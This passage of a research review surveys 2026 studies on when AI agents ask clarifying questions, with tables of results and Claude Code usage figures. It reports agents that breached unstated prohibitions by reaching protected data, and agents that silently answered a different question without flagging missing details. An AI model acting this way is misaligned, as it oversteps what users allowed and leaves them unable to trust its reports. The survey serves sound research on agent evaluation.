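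They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses, which are the programs that give a model its instructions and run its tools. Each model attempted every version three times in each harness, for a total of 20,160 runs. An agent succeeded if it finished the task and obeyed all the original constraints, including any missing from its instruction.

| Instruction | Finished | Succeeded | Asked a question | Estimated success with a reply |
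|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the last column is an estimate. For each run that contained a question, Huang and colleagues substituted the same model and harness's average result on the complete task. This assumes the user would have supplied everything missing.

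An agent that doesn't know what to produce usually gets stuck, and in almost a third of these runs it asked. But when the missing information is a prohibition, the agent has no reason to stop. It finished about as often as it did with complete instructions, and every finished run broke the unstated rule. Similarly, a seller who never imagines that a cow he believes is barren might be fertile won't raise the point.

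The score of zero is partly due to the design of the test, which gave agents tools that could reach protected data and instructions that didn't forbid using them. But the low rate of questions matters for anyone who relies on an agent to ask when in doubt, because agents asked least about the omissions that led them to break rules. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state prohibitions first.

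Success on complete tasks did not reliably predict success on incomplete ones. The two GPT models had the highest success rates with complete instructions but the lowest average rates with incomplete ones. The harness also affected how often agents asked questions. With the same five models, agents in one harness asked questions in 26.6 percent of the incomplete tasks, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three.

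### Good answers to the wrong question

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports with citations. They first collected 203 cases in which three junior researchers had asked an agent something, disliked the answer and rephrased the question. In 176 of them, the final question included information missing from the first. The junior researchers had most often left out the scope, such as a period or a population, followed by precise technical terms and preferences about the answer.

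Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from three sets of test questions, and gave both versions to DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools. Removing all of these details cut the agents' scores for answering the original question by 26 to 65 percent. The citations supported the agents' claims about as often as before, so a user who checked only the sources would not have noticed the drop.

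When all the details were missing, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13 to 18 percent of cases, depending on the set of questions, and the other two agents did so in 2 percent or less. The agents sometimes stated an assumption and continued, but in 48 to 93 percent of cases they gave no indication that anything was missing.

Some of the shortened questions gave the agents no sign that a detail was missing. One original question asked about using an inhaled drug to control bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Like Cohen's catchall price clause, the shorter question is general rather than vague, and nothing in its wording shows that the user has one operation in mind.

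For three of the four kinds of omission tested, reports that stated an assumption lost more points than reports that didn't. Stating the assumption may not have caused the larger loss. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice an omission mainly when it leaves the user's meaning very uncertain, and that reports in those cases would score badly anyway. The scores also don't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can spot a wrong one without working through the whole report.

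### Which details are worth a question

Some missing details matter much more than others. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) took 500 real software bug reports and had GPT-5 rewrite them without certain kinds of information. On a sample of 700 rewritten reports, a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8 to 23.7 percent. Details of the failure, such as an error message, seemed to matter most, followed by guidance on how to fix it, though the estimates overlapped too much to be sure of the order.

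They then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask about the details that mattered most and only those a typical user could provide. A user can easily share a stack trace, which records where a program crashed, but probably can't describe the program's internal state, even if that would help the agent more.

In the main test, which used 250 reports, CLARITI or another model asked its questions before the coding agent started work. A simulated user answered from the complete report. A question counted as answerable if its answer was in the complete report but not in the shortened one.

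| Source of the questions | Questions per report | Answerable | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | – | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 34% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 37% | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 37% | 36.8% |
| CLARITI, trained without a reward for answerable questions | 2.5 | 34% | 24.4% |
| No questions, complete report | 0 | – | 41.6% |

CLARITI and GPT-5 differed by only three repairs out of 250, so their questions were about equally useful overall, but CLARITI asked 41 percent fewer. It also needed fewer answers, roughly 1.1 per report compared with 1.9 for GPT-5. This is likely because a larger share of its questions concerned the failure itself, about 26 percent compared with 10 percent for GPT-5.

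When Vijayvargiya and colleagues retrained a model without rewarding answerable questions, success fell to 24.4 percent. They conclude that unanswerable questions do active harm, but the table makes this doubtful. The share of answerable questions fell only from 37 to 34 percent. GPT-5 nano's share was also 34 percent, yet its questions still raised success to 29.6 percent. Something else about the retrained model's questions probably made them less useful. The broader finding that success levels off as the number of questions rises is more secure.

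### When the answer arrives

An agent can also ask a good question too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give the example of an agent that takes 30 steps to build a table by calendar quarter before it finds out that the user meant fiscal quarters. To measure the harm from such delays, they used 84 task variants that each lacked a detail, and supplied it themselves at fixed points in the agent's work. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on all three sets of tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 on one.

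The table shows how often an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. "Goal" means the agent didn't know what to produce, and "input" means it didn't know which data to use. The first column gives percentages of the number of actions the model needed when it had the complete instruction.

| When the agent learned the detail | Tool use, goal | Tool use, input | Software repair, goal | Software repair, input |
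|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| 10 percent | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| 30 percent | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| 50 percent | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| 70 percent | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| 90 percent | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

In the tool-use tasks, which took only 6 to 20 actions, agents that learned the goal early did nearly as well as those that knew it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30 percent of the way through. The loss from a wrong guess therefore grows as the agent builds on the guess, whereas in the example of the archived files it was fixed. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually, perhaps because agents could find some of it by exploring.

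Gulati and colleagues write that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but in their own software results, agents that learned the detail 90 percent of the way through still did much better than agents that never learned it. Some of these tasks took a single action, so all five timings coincided and the decline looks flatter than it would in longer tasks. The numbers are also small, and the drop in the first column from 78 to 50 percent amounts to five of 18 pairings of a model with a task.

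Gulati and colleagues also gave three of the models a tool for asking questions and ran each through 100 sessions on a third set of tasks, which simulate office work. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52 percent of sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. They conclude that the models ask about goals too late. But supplying the goal made no reliable difference on these office tasks at any of the five points tested, so the evidence that earlier questions would have helped comes from other tasks. All three models are also several generations old.

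### Asking often and judging well

A developer who wants a model to ask more questions could reward it for each question about an ambiguous request. The model would then learn to ask about every request, because doing so would earn every reward and asking about clear requests would carry no penalty.

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) tested a model on questions about company accounts. About 16 percent of the questions were ambiguous. When instructed to always ask for clarification before answering, the model asked about every ambiguous question, but its answers scored only 0.177 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.312 when it always answered immediately.

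Their own method, CIGAsk, also penalises needless questions. During training, a model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous question. It loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one and 0.3 for asking about a clear one, and it gets nothing for answering a clear question directly. If $p$ is the chance that a question is ambiguous, these rewards alone favour asking when

$$0.3p-0.3(1-p) > -0.3p$$

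which simplifies to $p>1/3$. Without the penalty for needless questions, asking would pay at any $p$ above zero. However, the one-third threshold takes no account of the stakes, so it would be far too high for the agent that permanently deletes files.

A second reward in CIGAsk depends on how useful the user's reply is. An unchanging copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply, and the reward is larger when the reply raises that probability. In one example, a user asked for a figure that the accounts listed for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for more context, and the user repeated the question. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then answered correctly.

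With both rewards, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.795. It asked for clarification on 87.3 percent of the ambiguous questions and 26.0 percent of the clear ones. Without the first reward, those rates were only 17.1 and 3.6 percent.

Judgement accuracy is the share of all requests on which an agent decides correctly, by asking about the ambiguous ones and going ahead with the rest. It differs from the share of ambiguous requests that the agent asks about, because it also counts clear requests. The next table uses the rates reported by Li and colleagues to calculate results for 1,000 requests, of which 160 are ambiguous.

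| Policy | Needed questions | Needless questions | Judgement accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 160 | 840 | 16% |
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 84% |
| CIGAsk | 140 | 218 | 76% |
| CIGAsk without the first reward | 27 | 30 | 84% |

Counting only the needed questions an agent asks favours asking every time. Judgement accuracy can also mislead, because an agent that never asks scores well when few requests are ambiguous. It also treats a needless question and a missed one as equally bad, although one may do much more harm than the other. CIGAsk asks 358 questions to get 140 useful ones, so it beats never asking if the benefit of a useful question is at least 2.6 times the burden of asking one.

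Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, avoid labelling requests as ambiguous or clear. (This is a different Huang from the one behind *AM-BENCH*.) They train a model on the difference that a question makes to its own results. From the same point in a conversation, the model repeatedly continues on its own and repeatedly continues after asking a particular question. The value of question $z$ at point $h$ is

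$$g(h,z)=Q(h,z)-V(h)$$

where $Q$ is the average result after asking and $V$ is the average result without the question. A question that doesn't improve the result, like the one about the breakfast table, therefore earns nothing.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, and compared CLEAT with 13 other methods in ten settings. CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten. On requests that test when to ask, its judgement accuracy was 84.0 percent, compared with 77.5 percent for the best alternative and 65.7 percent for the untrained model. Its advantage was large in travel planning (63.7 against 50.5 percent) but negligible in telephone support (24.9 against 24.2 percent).

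The method requires researchers to return a user to the same moment and question them again, which is impossible with a live person. It also counts the burden of a question only if the test penalizes asking. Otherwise, a question that improves the result very slightly has a positive value, however annoying it is.

### Simulated users

In most of the tests where agents received replies, another model played the user. This is a weakness because the model always has the answer and replies no matter how many questions the agent asks. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a simulated client answers a coding agent from the complete requirements, and a supervisor model checks each reply for accuracy before the agent sees it. Real clients often don't know what they want until they see a draft.

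These tests therefore count the benefit of a question but often leave out the burden it puts on the user. *ClarEval* (2026) and *CONTRA* (2026) are partial exceptions. The scripted users in *ClarEval* may give incomplete answers or introduce new ambiguities. *CONTRA* limits coding agents to five questions, which stops them from asking endlessly but treats an easy question and a tedious one as equally burdensome.

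Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, try to measure the cost directly. They calculate the attention that an agent demands in a session as

$$A=\sum_q\big[\,1+e(q)+w(q)\,\big]$$

Each question $q$ adds one unit to the user's burden, plus up to one unit for the effort of understanding it, $e(q)$, and up to one more if it was avoidable, $w(q)$. Asking a customer to confirm her only order is avoidable because the agent can look up the order, but asking whether she would accept a particular replacement is not, because only she can decide.

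The tests covered eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks, first with no limit on questions and then with limits of one, two or three. The limits reduced the demand on users' attention by 36 to 73 percent, and the agents kept 86 to 94 percent of their task score. Checking each planned question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the demand by another 13 percent, with little further loss in score. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 asked most effectively, gaining more than twice as much from each unit of attention as any other model.

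A model estimated how much effort the agents' questions took and how avoidable they were. To check the result, human raters compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. When they saw a difference, they agreed with the formula 75 percent of the time about which conversation took more effort. But the raters read transcripts of simulated customers, so the study doesn't measure how people feel when an agent keeps asking them questions.

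### How real people respond

A clarifying question can also change how carefully people check an agent's answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or buying a smart lock. Half first answered two clarifying questions. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the person's instructions. For example, the instructions for the lock required installation within a week, and one clarifying question was about who should install it.

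People who answered the questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations, asked for fewer changes and accepted more recommendations unaltered, including the faulty ones. They were especially likely to miss a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher.

The recommendations in this group also followed the preferences people had just given, so some of the effect may come from the tailored answers rather than from the questions. Either way, an agent that counts only the time taken to reply will underestimate the cost of asking. Suppose 10 percent of an agent's answers contain an unrelated mistake that costs 200 dollars if the user misses it. If asking a question raises the chance that the user misses the mistake from 50 to 60 percent, the cost of asking rises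 by an average of 2 dollars.

There is little direct evidence that questions tire people. Zheng and colleagues mention an earlier study in which clarifying questions increased trust but took more mental effort. In *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), 11 of 30 interviews by an AI agent ended early. Patients stopped two of these after more than an hour because they were taking too long. But a clinical interview is far longer than a couple of questions about a task, and some patients enjoyed it.

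Participants in *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) generally didn't find an AI assistant disruptive when it offered help unprompted. But these were offers of help, and users have to do some work to answer a clarifying question.

### Questions from an agent in daily use

Anthropic has published figures on how often Claude Code, its coding agent, asks real users for input. They cover 500,000 interactive sessions, according to captions reproduced by MarketNews. On the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4 percent of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1 percent, the software company Cosmic reports. Both rates rose as goals became more complex, but Claude's rose faster.

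Only a minority of these stops concerned vague instructions. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* gives Anthropic's breakdown, in which 35 percent of stops offered the user a choice between approaches, 21 percent gathered diagnostic information and 13 percent clarified a vague request. In 32 percent of the cases where people interrupted Claude, they did so to supply missing technical context. A question might have saved work in some of those cases, but in others it may have been less work for Claude to start and wait for a correction.

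Experienced users seem to prefer correcting Claude to approving each step. CFA UK quotes Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, but they still let more than 90 percent of Claude's steps proceed without interruption, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

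These figures come from people doing real work, so they are a useful check on the simulations. But they count questions without showing whether the answers improved the work, how long people took to reply, or how often Claude guessed wrongly when it should have asked.
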